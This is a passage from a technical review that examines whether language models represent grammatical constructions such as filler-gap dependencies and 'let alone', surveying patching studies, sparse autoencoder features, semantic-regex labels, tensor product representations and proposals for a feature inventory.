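A direction from the other construction got 74% of the usual score on questions and 63% on topicalisation. These scores are logarithms, so even a score of 6.21 means the swap shifted the odds by a factor of about 500. Across training, directions scored 1.33 higher on their own construction than on the other, a medium-sized difference ($d = 0.52$). The effects were weak after 10 million words and became strong only after about 50 million.

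The researchers conclude that the model learns representations specific to constructions and even to particular items, with some sharing. I would put more weight on the sharing, because the two constructions also differ in their fillers (*who* versus *the author*) and final punctuation, and either difference could account for part of the loss. Surprisingly, transfer was stronger from the rare construction to the common one than in the other direction, but this asymmetry disappeared in versions of the model with more training.

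### Which components do the work?

Two constructions could share a direction in their activations even if different components produce it. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) therefore patched individual components of Pythia 1B, including its attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

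Three heads in the middle layers stood out for all of the same seven filler-gap constructions. Earlier layers process the filler, these heads carry information about it to the verb, and later layers use it to predict the next word. The heads also stood out in 20 sentences from real text. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also had shared mechanisms, though in different places. During training, scores on embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000. Scores on pseudo-clefts, which are about 15 times rarer in one English corpus, were still below their final level at step 10,000. Both constructions ended up relying on the same mechanism.

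The results differed for negative polarity items such as *any* and *ever*. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight contexts that allow them, including "No student has…", "if", "only" and questions. The components that mattered varied across contexts. With "no", for example, some attention effects came earlier than in the other contexts.

*Let alone* is also a negative polarity item. A constructicon could have one general entry for such expressions, from which *let alone* would inherit its need for a negative. Pythia 1B doesn't appear to have a single mechanism that could serve as that entry. Kumon and Yanaka didn't test *let alone*, so it might still share parts of its mechanism with *any* in particular contexts, such as after *no*.

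The three heads found for filler-gap constructions also affect other kinds of grammar. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model improved or held steady on nearly all the filler-gap pairs, including types the researchers had not used to find the heads. But it also improved on pronouns, quantifiers, negative polarity items, and agreement between a verb and a distant subject. These heads may carry information about sentence structure in general. If so, "filler-gap construction" would be too narrow a label for them, and they would lack the consistent meaning or function that a construction needs.

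Kumon and Yanaka also found that DAS directions failed on sentences with new words and new templates, whereas patching still identified the same components. The failure is a good reason to distrust the exact DAS scores. It is weaker evidence against the claim that constructions share a mechanism, because patching supports that claim independently.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) responded to the criticism in a later DAS study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They learned directions in one language and tested them in others, across fifteen languages and four models. The directions still generally transferred in an added control where the words to predict were new. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. In their regression, grammatical distance had a significant negative effect on transfer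 for filler-gap constructions and two kinds of agreement, at every position tested.

Like a feature for plurals in many languages, a direction shared by English and Italian questions would represent something more abstract than a construction of either language. It could still be part of both constructions.

### Some families share more than others

How many units constructions share also depends on which ones a researcher compares. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on all 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP. For each type, they found the 1% of positions in the activations that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and compared these sets across types.

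Linguists group the types into 12 categories. The overlap between sets averaged 69% among types of agreement between a determiner and a noun ("this book", "these books"), and 40% among types of agreement between a subject and a verb. Different categories of agreement shared 15–23% of their positions with each other, but only 6–8% with the other categories. Types of quantifiers and irregular word forms shared very little even within their own category.

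Setting the selected positions to zero reduced accuracy on the matching sentences by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random positions. The loss ranged from under 1 point in one model to 21 in another. Zero may be an unnatural value for these positions, which is the weakness Hanna and colleagues describe. The comparison with random positions doesn't fully solve this if the selected positions tend to have unusually large activations.

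"Agreement" looks like a useful category for these models, but "quantifiers" doesn't. Since a linguistic category can fit one family of phenomena without others fitting theirs, we can infer little from a shared mechanism for gaps about whether *let alone* and *never mind* also share one.

### What happens with sparse features?

None of the studies in the last three subsections used SAE features. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, did, but they looked for something other than constructions. They asked whether models have features that detect broken grammatical rules. Their tests covered six models and 13 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP. For each feature $j$, they averaged over sentence pairs and token positions to get

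$$\Phi_j = \text{average of } \big(z_{j,\text{ungrammatical}} - z_{j,\text{grammatical}}\big)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activation. They then removed the features with the highest scores and applied three tests:

1. Ungrammatical sentences should become more probable.
2. Grammatical sentences should hardly change.
3. The effect should be greater on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones.

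Every model passed the first test for many phenomena but usually failed the second and third. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, passed all three tests at the same layer with a statistically significant result. For filler-gap dependencies in GPT-2, removing the top 15 features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.59, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.20, above the second test's limit of 0.05.

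The third test is stricter than its description suggests. Its formula requires ungrammatical sentences to end up more probable than grammatical ones, not just to gain more. Agreement between determiners and nouns failed the test in GPT-2 even though the ungrammatical sentences gained 0.19 and the grammatical ones only 0.05. But the second test doesn't have this problem, and most cases still fail it, so the features were rarely specific to violations.

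Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may have missed the right features, absorption may have hidden them, or the information may be spread over several layers. A constructionist might not expect a model to have features that detect errors. On that view, a sentence is odd because no combination of known constructions fits it well, and a model could give it a low probability without such features. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against a mechanism that checks rules, and hardly any evidence against constructions.

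SAE features for a single, simpler pattern, subject-verb agreement, have been easier to find. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* traces how Pythia-70M predicts *are* after "the men in the park". One feature marks a plural noun, another marks the plural subject of the main clause, and a third makes a plural verb more likely. Removing plural features from a plural subject made the model predict a singular verb, and adding them to a singular subject made it predict a plural one. The corresponding singular features had less effect, so singular may be the model's default. Two larger models gave similar results.

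Even subject-verb agreement, which a linguist could describe as one pattern, takes several features in sequence. Each has a clear label, but none represents the whole relation between the subject and the verb. If *let alone* works the same way, the construction would describe a chain of features rather than a single feature.

### Are form and meaning in the same place?

Hanna and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about whether models keep form and meaning together. They compared five formal tasks, such as agreement and the use of *ever*, with five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box.

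For each task, they looked for a circuit, which is a small set of connections between components that can do the task almost alone. They measured this by leaving the circuit intact and replacing everything else with activations from a misleading input. If $m$ is the full model's performance, $m_C$ the circuit's, and $m_0$ the performance when the whole model gets the misleading input, the circuit's faithfulness is

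$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

They kept the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. They then compared the circuits in two ways across five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| Circuits compared | Shared connections (median) | Faithfulness on the other task (median) |
|---|---|---|
| two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| one formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

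The figures for shared connections use the same overlap measure as Dunn and Tayyar Madabushi's comparison of grammars. For two circuits of equal size, a score of 0.15 means they share about 26% of their connections, and 0.11 means about 20%. Formal circuits overlapped with each other only slightly more than with functional ones. But a circuit did somewhat better on other tasks of its own kind, and grouping the tasks by this measure separated the formal ones from the functional ones.

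"Functional" here means reasoning and knowledge of the world, which is not what construction grammarians mean by a construction's function. One of the formal tasks even tests word meaning, since the model has to complete "Roses are a type of" with *flower*. These results therefore don't show that models store a construction's form in one place and its meaning in another.

They do suggest a possible division for *let alone*. Recognizing that it needs a negative resembles the formal tasks, whereas concluding that a huge rock is harder to lift than a tiny one depends on knowledge about rocks. Researchers could look for a circuit for each ability in Pythia-12B, which has both. If the circuit for the negative also helped produce the inference after *let alone*, but not after *or*, part of the model would connect this form with this meaning. If neither circuit helped with the other task, "the *let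 alone* construction" would be a poor label for any part of either circuit.

### General rules or inherited constructions?

In the generative tradition, questions and clefts share a mechanism because one general rule produces both. Construction grammarians can explain this with a general filler-gap construction from which both inherit. Finding a shared direction or attention head in a model therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

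The partial transfer could reflect either inheritance or a general rule that the model applies imperfectly, especially in sentences with unusual words. Inheritance seems the better fit at first, because we would expect constructions that differ in frequency and form to share only some properties. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfectly applied rule is also possible, and add that human grammar may be just as fuzzy. A flexible enough constructicon could accommodate nearly any amount of sharing, so its defenders need to predict in advance which constructions share which properties.

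The theories differ more clearly on what remains after removing the shared part. "It was the boy that the man liked" suggests that the man liked the boy and nobody else. If clefts have their own entry in a constructicon, the model should have something that links this suggestion to the cleft's form. If they are only a by-product of general rules, the gap, the individual words and other general mechanisms should account for everything.

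To test this, researchers could learn a gap direction from the other constructions and block its effect on clefts. They would then use one set of clefts to look for a second direction that controls the "nobody else" inference, and try it on clefts with entirely different nouns and verbs. For comparison, they would also need sentences that share many words with clefts but aren't clefts, such as "It was clear that the man liked her", and sentences that have the same implication in a different form, such as "The man liked only the boy".

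A second direction that worked on new clefts but on neither near miss would be evidence that the model represents a specific construction linked to a general one. If the direction also worked on the sentence with *only*, it would represent a more general meaning and be better described as a concept. If it failed on clefts with new words, it would be tied to particular words or phrases. Finding no second direction would be weaker evidence for general rules, since the information might be spread over several directions or layers.

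None of these studies ran such a test. For now, if a feature is active on both questions and clefts and makes the model predict a missing object, researchers should label it with that shared property rather than with one of the two constructions.

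## Whether sparse features behave like templates with open slots

Finding a mechanism that several constructions share doesn't show whether any single feature works like a template, with some words fixed and other positions open. Prose labels don't help much, because they rarely make clear which parts of a pattern can vary. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a formal language for labels that distinguishes fixed words from open positions. If many features need such labels, they at least resemble constructions in their observable behavior.

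### Labels written as patterns

A regular expression, or regex, is a formula that programmers use to search text for a pattern, such as any four digits followed by a comma. A semantic regex is a similar formula whose patterns are made of words and categories of meaning. To design the language for semantic regexes, Boggust and colleagues looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a website that shows SAE features alongside the text that activates them. When they repeatedly found a pattern that the language couldn't express, they added a component for it. They stopped when the language could describe every feature they examined.

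| Part | What it matches | Example | Text that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbol | an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "a splash of color" |
| lexeme | any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" |
| field | anything in a category of meaning | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| context | a pattern, but only in a certain kind of text | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "a blue state", but not "blue skies" |
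| sequence | one pattern directly followed by another | `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` | "President Lincoln" |
| optional part | a pattern with or without one of its parts | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose", "a daisy" |

A vertical bar between two patterns means that either will do.

These parts correspond quite well to the terms of construction grammar. A symbol is a fixed word, a lexeme is a fixed word whose ending can change (like *blow* in "blow one's nose"), and a field is a slot that accepts words with a certain kind of meaning. One GPT-2 feature, active on "expected to" and its variants, has the label `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`. Another, active on times such as "7 p.m.", has the label `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, with one slot and one fixed part. In their conference slides, Boggust and colleagues give an example with two slots,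 `[:symbol born:][:field location:][:field date:]`.

The language can't express everything a construction may require. In "day upon day", both nouns must be the same, but `[:field unit of time:][:symbol upon:][:field unit of time:]` would also match "day upon week". A sequence also covers only adjacent parts, whereas *let alone* needs a negative several words earlier. The context part accepts any description, so one could write "negated sentence" there, but the pattern would then rely on prose for one of the construction's main restrictions.

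The language could still describe every feature in the survey. This is only weak evidence that features don't require the same noun in both slots, because phrases like "day upon week" almost never occur in real text. A feature with this requirement would therefore have the same activating examples as one that accepted any two units of time.

### How accurate are the patterns?

Boggust and colleagues compared patterns with prose by having GPT-4o-mini write one pattern and two prose labels for each feature. It wrote the pattern from the feature's ten strongest examples. It wrote one prose label from 20 examples with the active tokens marked, and the other from five examples given as lists of tokens with their activation strengths. The table shows average scores for 100 features per layer of Gemma 2 2B, from an SAE with about 16,000 entries.

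| Score | Pattern | Prose from marked text | Prose from token lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| clarity | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| faithfulness | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Paulo and colleagues used detection and fuzzing to score feature labels. The clarity score measures how reliably new text that a model writes from the label activates the feature more than random text does. The faithfulness score compares how well the label fits what the model under study writes when researchers strengthen the feature and when they remove it.

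Boggust and colleagues conclude that patterns are as accurate as prose. They tested whether patterns scored at most 5% lower than prose. Patterns met that standard for clarity in all three SAEs studied, but for detection only in GPT-2's. So the conclusion holds against the weaker kind of prose label but somewhat overstates how well patterns do against the stronger one. Some of the gap may come from the labelling model, which had learned the pattern language from a short definition and a few examples and sometimes made grammatical mistakes in it. But the ranking changed little when they used the stronger GPT-4o.

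The patterns are shorter than the prose labels. Their median length is 41 characters, compared with 139 for prose from marked text and 55 for prose from token lists. The pattern for "expected to" takes 30 characters, including brackets. The corresponding prose label adds that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction about future events.

Patterns are also more consistent than prose labels. When Boggust and colleagues labelled the same GPT-2 features several times from different samples of activating text, the patterns were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for prose labels from token lists and 0% for prose labels from marked text. The test favours short labels, since two long sentences can mean the same thing without matching word for word. The patterns still differed about two thirds of the time, though sometimes only trivially, as when one label lists "fruit"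 and "Fruit" separately and another lists only "fruit".

Consistent labels help researchers notice when two features do the same thing. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma were both active on the word "Advertisement". Their prose labels differed, but both received the pattern `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. Consistency could also worsen McCann's problem of colliding labels, because two features would receive the same label if they differed only in ways the language can't express.

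### More complex patterns in later layers

Researchers can also use a pattern's structure to count how many features take more than one part to describe. Boggust and colleagues labelled 1,000 features in every layer of the same SAEs. The share of labels that consist of a single symbol, lexeme or field falls from early to later layers, while sequences and patterns joined by a vertical bar become more common. The average number of parts also rises, and fields become more common while lexemes become rarer.

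If features behave like templates, we should expect more template-like features in later layers, but the trend combines two different kinds of complexity. One is a sequence, such as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, which resembles a construction. The other is a set of alternatives separated by a vertical bar, which may only show that a feature responds to unrelated things, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, which is not a construction.

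Even a label that describes a sequence may include more than the feature requires. In ordinary text, "p.m." nearly always follows a time, so a feature that responded only to "p.m." would have the same strongest examples as one that also required the time. A phrase like "the p.m. shift" would distinguish them. If the feature is just as active there, `[:symbol p.m.:]` is the better label, because the slot for a time reflects English usage rather than what the feature responds to.

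### Can people use these labels?

Boggust and colleagues also tested the labels on 24 AI experts at their institution. Each expert saw three patterns and three prose labels, each for a different GPT-2 feature. For each label, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran the phrases through the model and subtracted the feature's activation on the near miss from its highest activation on the other three phrases.

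On 9 of the 12 features, people did at least as well with patterns as with prose labels. Everyone who saw the pattern for "p.m." included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who saw the prose label took it to mean any time in the evening. Prose labels worked much better for two features. One of these was active on days of the week within full sentences, and its pattern, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many people to write just "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

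Only about six people read each label. The researchers also picked features for which both labels were already accurate, so the study measures how well people understand a good pattern, not how often a feature has one. Its use of near misses is still an advantage over most scoring methods.

### Form without function

A construction pairs a form with a function, but semantic regexes describe only the form. The pattern `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` fits "Rain is expected to fall", which is a forecast, and "You are expected to arrive at nine", which is an instruction. It also fits "She expects to finish early", which reports her own plan. But it excludes "We expect her to finish early", although a linguist might well group this sentence with the others.

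One result from the user study suggests that leaving out the function was right for this feature's input side. A participant who had read the prose label, which mentions anticipation, wrote a sentence about a man who didn't know the meaning of the phrase "expected to". They intended it as a near miss because nobody in the sentence anticipates anything, but the feature was highly active. It seems to respond to the words even when someone is only mentioning them.

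The feature could still have a function in the output, for example by making a verb more likely to come next. Only the faithfulness score measures such effects, and patterns scored no better on it than prose. The scores also depend heavily on which models are used to write and judge the labels. On their project page, Boggust and colleagues list faithfulness scores of 21% to 32% for GPT-2 features with their usual model, depending on the type of label. With GPT-4o, the scores are 6% to 13%, and prose labels drop from the highest score to the lowest. None of the labels seems to describe effects well, which is unsurprising because the labelling model was given only text that activates the feature. Boggust and colleagues suggest that future languages could distinguish input features from output features.

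### How a vector can store who did what

A label can describe a template even if the model has nothing that corresponds to a slot. A model has slots only if its activations record which word fills which position. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that if an activation were just the sum of one direction per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation, because the order of addition makes no difference.

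Zhang and McCoy's formula avoids this problem because it multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its position before adding. It is a tensor product representation, a method that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Here the position is the role, and the word that occupies it is the filler. For "the actor will see the chef", the formula gives

$$H = f_{\text{actor}}\, r_{\text{subject}}^{\top} + f_{\text{see}}\, r_{\text{verb}}^{\top} + f_{\text{chef}}\, r_{\text{object}}^{\top}$$

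Each product is a grid of numbers that contains every number in $f$ multiplied by every number in $r$. A small example without the verb shows how this works. Let *actor* be $(2, 1)$ and *chef* $(0, 2)$, and let the subject role be $(1, 0)$ and the object role $(1, 1)$. Then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\3 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

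If the chef sees the actor instead, the rows of the grid are $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$, so the two sentences no longer look the same.

To find out who the subject is, we multiply the grid by the vector that picks out the subject role, here $(1, -1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\3 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the vector for *actor*. This step is called unbinding. For the reversed sentence, the same multiplication gives $(0, 2)$, the vector for *chef*.

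An activation in a real model is a list, not a grid, so Zhang and McCoy write the grid out as a list, $\mathrm{vec}(H)$, and approximate the activation as

$$x \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}(H) + b$$

They leave the language model unchanged and fit the word vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to its activations at the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. Using only the three words and their roles, this formula captured 64–74% of the variation in three language models and 90–94% in three embedding models, which developers train specifically to summarise a text as a single vector.

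### An SAE built from words and roles

Zhang and McCoy used the fitted vectors to build their SAEs with 159 features, one for each word in each role. In the small example, the dot product for "*actor* as subject" is 5 for "the actor will see the chef" and 2 for the reversed sentence. The second number isn't zero because the vectors for *actor* and *chef* overlap.

For comparison, they trained ordinary SAEs that keep only the largest coefficients, and matched each feature to the word and role it fitted best. The table shows how much of the variation each SAE reconstructed and the average quality of its features. A feature's quality is the probability that it is more active on a random sentence with its word in the right role than on a random sentence without it, so chance is 50%.

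| Model | Ordinary SAE: variation | Ordinary SAE: quality | Built SAE: variation | Built SAE: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 98.0% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 98.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.9% | 80.8% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 94.1% | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 98.4% | 94.0% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

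The built SAEs nearly always respond to the right word in the right role. The ordinary SAEs come close in the three language models, although their training included no information about roles. However, the sentences differed only in subject, verb and object, so features had little else to respond to. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy also chose the training settings that gave the highest quality.

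In the language models, the formula captured at most 74% of the variation, while the SAEs built from it captured 98–99%. This is probably because the formula receives only three words, while the SAE receives the activation itself and can set 159 coefficients to any strength. Those coefficients can carry information unrelated to which pairs are present, so the lower figure is the better estimate of how much the words and roles explain.

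In a third test, Zhang and McCoy checked whether this structure affects what a model does. They asked OLMo 2 to complete "The actor will see the student. The student will be seen by the". Ordinary patching can change the answer to *linguist* by inserting activations from a prompt about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead used their formula to calculate how the activations would differ if only the filler of the subject role changed. Across layers and words, patching with this calculated difference had almost identical effects on the answer to ordinary patching ($r = 0.9998$).

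### Filled slots and open slots

The 159 features cover only three roles, and each represents a filled slot, such as *actor* as the subject. This suggests that no single feature represents the open subject slot, though Zhang and McCoy did not test this. The slot would exist only as a pattern across the 77 features for its possible fillers. All 77 unbind the subject role, and the one for the sentence's actual subject should normally be the most active.

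If larger SAEs work the same way, researchers who label features one at a time could overlook open slots. For *X is the new Y*, a dictionary might have one feature for *orange* as X, another for *chips* as X, and so on. Auto-interpretation would give each a reasonable label that names a word or a concept. Researchers would see the construction only if they noticed that these features are alternatives for the same position.

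A model is unlikely to store every noun-slot pair as its own vector, as McCoy and colleagues also argue, because there are too many pairs. As a rough count, 20,000 nouns and 1,000 slots that accept them would make 20 million pairs, more than the 16 million entries in the GPT-4 dictionary. Storing nouns and slots separately takes only 21,000 vectors. An SAE with a feature for each pair might therefore divide up something that the model builds from reusable parts. This differs from feature splitting, where the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, because here each filler would need its own feature however large the dictionary was.

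Results from held-out pairs of nouns and roles support the idea of reusable parts. Zhang and McCoy refitted their formula for the embedding models after removing every sentence that had one of seven nouns as its subject or one of seven others as its object. The formula captured 95% of the variation on sentences with those pairs, compared with 97% on sentences without them. So the subject role works in much the same way for a new noun as for the others, as we would expect of an open slot. However, the pairs were new only to the formula, since the models' training text probably included many sentences about what a professor will do.

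The experiment could not have revealed a feature for an open slot, even if the models have one. Every sentence had a subject, a verb and an object, and the constant $b$ absorbs anything that is the same in every sentence, including the presence of these slots. To look for a feature for the object slot, researchers would need sentences with and without an object, such as "the actor will see the chef" and "the actor will sleep".

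The "p.m." feature may also be an exception to the inference. If it does require a time, a single feature covers every time that can fill the slot. This could be because times have something in common that other words lack, or because a feature at "p.m." need not depend on which time came before. At the end of a sentence, by contrast, the model may still need the information that the subject was an actor. Whether a slot looks open or filled could therefore depend on where in the sentence researchers look.

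### Is the subject role a grammatical slot?

All of Zhang and McCoy's 29,645 sentences follow the frame "the … will … the …". The subject is always the second word, so their results can't show whether the models represent a grammatical subject or just a second word. Zhang and McCoy also chose the roles themselves instead of discovering them.

McCoy and colleagues tested the difference on seven language models, using sentences with varied structures, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". They trained a separate network to reconstruct each sentence from the activation at its full stop. They then replaced the activation with an approximation built from words and roles, and checked whether the network could still do so. It consistently reconstructed sentences better when the roles counted a word's position from both ends of the sentence than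 when they were grammatical.

This result counts against reading these roles as the slots of constructions. In "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", the slot before *let alone* is defined by its relation to the construction, not by how many words come before it. But the test covers only full stops, where a model may just record the words in order. Grammatical roles could still be represented at other tokens, and the work on filler-gap constructions suggests that models use sentence structure when predicting the next word.

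McCoy and colleagues also edited activations according to grammatical position. In the activations for a sentence about a clever doctor who helped a lawyer, they moved *clever* from the subject's adjective position to the object's. The network then behaved as if the sentence had been about a clever lawyer.

### Features belong to tokens, constructions to spans

A construction usually spans several words, but an ordinary SAE receives one token's activation at a time. The model's attention heads can bring information about earlier words into that activation, but the SAE produces each token's list of active features without using the previous token's list.

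In the sentence about the rocks, one feature might mark the negative at *couldn't* and another might mark the fixed phrase at *alone*, but the contrast is complete only at *one*. So the construction might correspond to a single feature at the last word, a series of different features, or one feature that stays active for the whole span.

Labelling is hardest in the first of these cases. The active token would be *one* here, *general* in the sentence about the war and *Warsaw* in the sentence about the journey. These are unrelated nouns, and what the examples have in common comes a few words earlier, so a labelling model that concentrated on the marked words could miss it. A semantic regex has the same difficulty, because it describes a stretch of text without specifying the token at which the feature becomes active.

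### SAEs that carry information across tokens

Recent SAEs are designed to represent information that lasts longer than one token. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues assume in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that the meaning of a text changes slowly while its syntax changes from word to word. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should be active on "plants" and then stop.

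They reserve a fifth of the dictionary for slowly changing features and add a term to the training loss. Let $z_t$ be the activity of these features at token $t$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. In one direction, the term for a token is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{s(z_t,\, z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t,\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

where the sum runs over the token's own passage and the other passages in the same training batch. Suppose there is just one other passage. If the similarity is 0.9 with the previous token of the same passage and 0.1 with the other passage, the term is 0.37. If the similarities are the other way round, it is 1.17. Training therefore favours features that stay the same within a passage and differ between passages.

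These features were much better than those of ordinary SAEs for identifying the subject of exam questions, and the dictionary as a whole lost little or no information about parts of speech. But the division leaves no obvious place for a construction like *let alone*, which spans several words and has a meaning that isn't the topic of the passage. The training loss allows a feature that switches on for ten tokens and then off again, but it would be lower for a feature that stays on for the whole passage.

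Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid deciding in advance which features should last. They give each feature a state $h$, which the SAE updates at every token by mixing the old state with the feature's current activation $a$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, h_{\text{old}} + (1 - \lambda)\, a$$

The SAE learns a separate $\lambda$ for each feature, between 0 and 0.999, and reconstructs the model's activation from the states. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a state loses half its strength in about seven tokens, and with $\lambda = 0.999$, in about 690. In the sentence about the rocks, *alone* comes seven tokens after *couldn't*, counting the comma. A negation feature with $\lambda = 0.9$ would still have 48% of its strength at *alone*, but one with $\lambda = 0.5$ would have less than 1%.

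In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, most features were fast, and only a small group lasted long. The fast ones often responded to short lexical or grammatical patterns, and their labels scored higher than those of slow features (0.93 against 0.84 in Pythia). The slowest 1% mostly tracked broad subjects. Slower features activated more often on punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones on nouns. *Let alone* behaves in many ways like a conjunction, so features with intermediate values of $\lambda$ that respond to conjunctions would be a reasonable place to look for it.

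To show that information persists in ordinary SAE features, Luo and colleagues compared normal documents with documents made by joining sentences from different sources. A signal along a feature's direction faded more slowly in the normal documents. They weren't looking for constructions, and this comparison would hide them, because the joined documents keep each sentence intact and so preserve nearly every construction. The slower fading reflects the continuity of the document.

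Each state also carries forward the history of only its own feature. An SAE of this kind could have the negation and contrast features both active at the end of the sentence, but nothing in it connects them or records which phrase filled which slot. A construction would still have to appear as a combination of features unless the underlying language model had already combined the parts.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains an SAE on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. In its example, a chatbot falsely states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. An ordinary SAE, with its features summed over the turn, found features for digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE also found a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles about digits.

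Averaging is less suitable for constructions because it removes most of what distinguishes one token from the next. One of Der and colleagues' example turns has 351 tokens, so a ten-token construction would make up less than 3% of it. When they used the averaged SAE to reconstruct single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the size of the activations, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been better. The ordinary SAE's error was 0.16. A combined version, in which half of the dictionary also had to reconstruct the average, had an error of 0.17 on single tokens and 0.12 on averages.

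The same method works for spans of any length. Researchers could average over clauses, or over just the words that belong to a *let alone* construction, and see which features appear. They would have to mark the boundaries first, so they could test a list of known constructions but not discover new ones.

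## What a principled inventory of features would need

Researchers who found a feature for *let alone* by averaging over marked spans would still need to describe it in a way that others could use and check. A reader given only the label "the *let alone* construction" couldn't tell whether a similar feature in another layer is the same one, what the feature makes the model do, or what evidence would count against the label. Answering such questions requires a feature ontology, which is a stated set of kinds of feature with rules for telling apart both the kinds and the individual features.

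### When two features count as one

Gemma has two "Advertisement" features in different layers. Without a rule for deciding when two features are the same, one researcher could count these as one feature and another could count them as two.

Comparing feature directions works for two SAEs trained on the same layer, but not for two different models. Behaviour is easier to compare across models. Two features could count as the same kind if they are active on nearly the same tokens of a shared corpus and removing either one has nearly the same effect.

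Deciding whether two features are active on nearly the same words needs some care because of absorption. Suppose one SAE has a feature active on 1,000 words that start with S, and another SAE has a feature active on 900 of these and nothing else. The overlap is 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.95 would class the features as different kinds. But if the missing 100 words are all occurrences of "short", absorption probably explains the gap, and the inventory should list "short" as an exception.

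Each feature therefore needs two identifiers, one for its dictionary entry and one for its kind. The inventory could then list the 101 features that experts labelled "plural nouns" separately and group them into as many kinds as their behaviour supports. Because SAEs share only some of their features, the inventory should also list the SAEs in which researchers have found each kind.

### Separate entries for input and output

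One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that strengthening it makes a model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature relates to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An inventory would need separate fields for what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model write, because listing this one only under business or only under war would mislead.

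Gur-Arieh and colleagues described a feature's effect on the model's output in two ways. In the first, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and took the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. In the second, they strengthened the feature on 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. A language model then turned the resulting list of tokens into a description.

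They scored descriptions of about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge model read three sets of texts, each written while a different feature was strengthened, and had to pick the set that fitted the description. Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and those based on output did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 points. For Gemma 2, combining the methods improved both scores by 6 to 10 points over the best single method.

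The input test is lenient, since averages of 2.0 and 1.9 would pass. A comparison by hand of 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests is more informative. The input and output descriptions were similar for 41 features. The output description was more general for 23, and the two gave a fuller picture together for another 23. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. A single description field would have lost information for more than half of these features.

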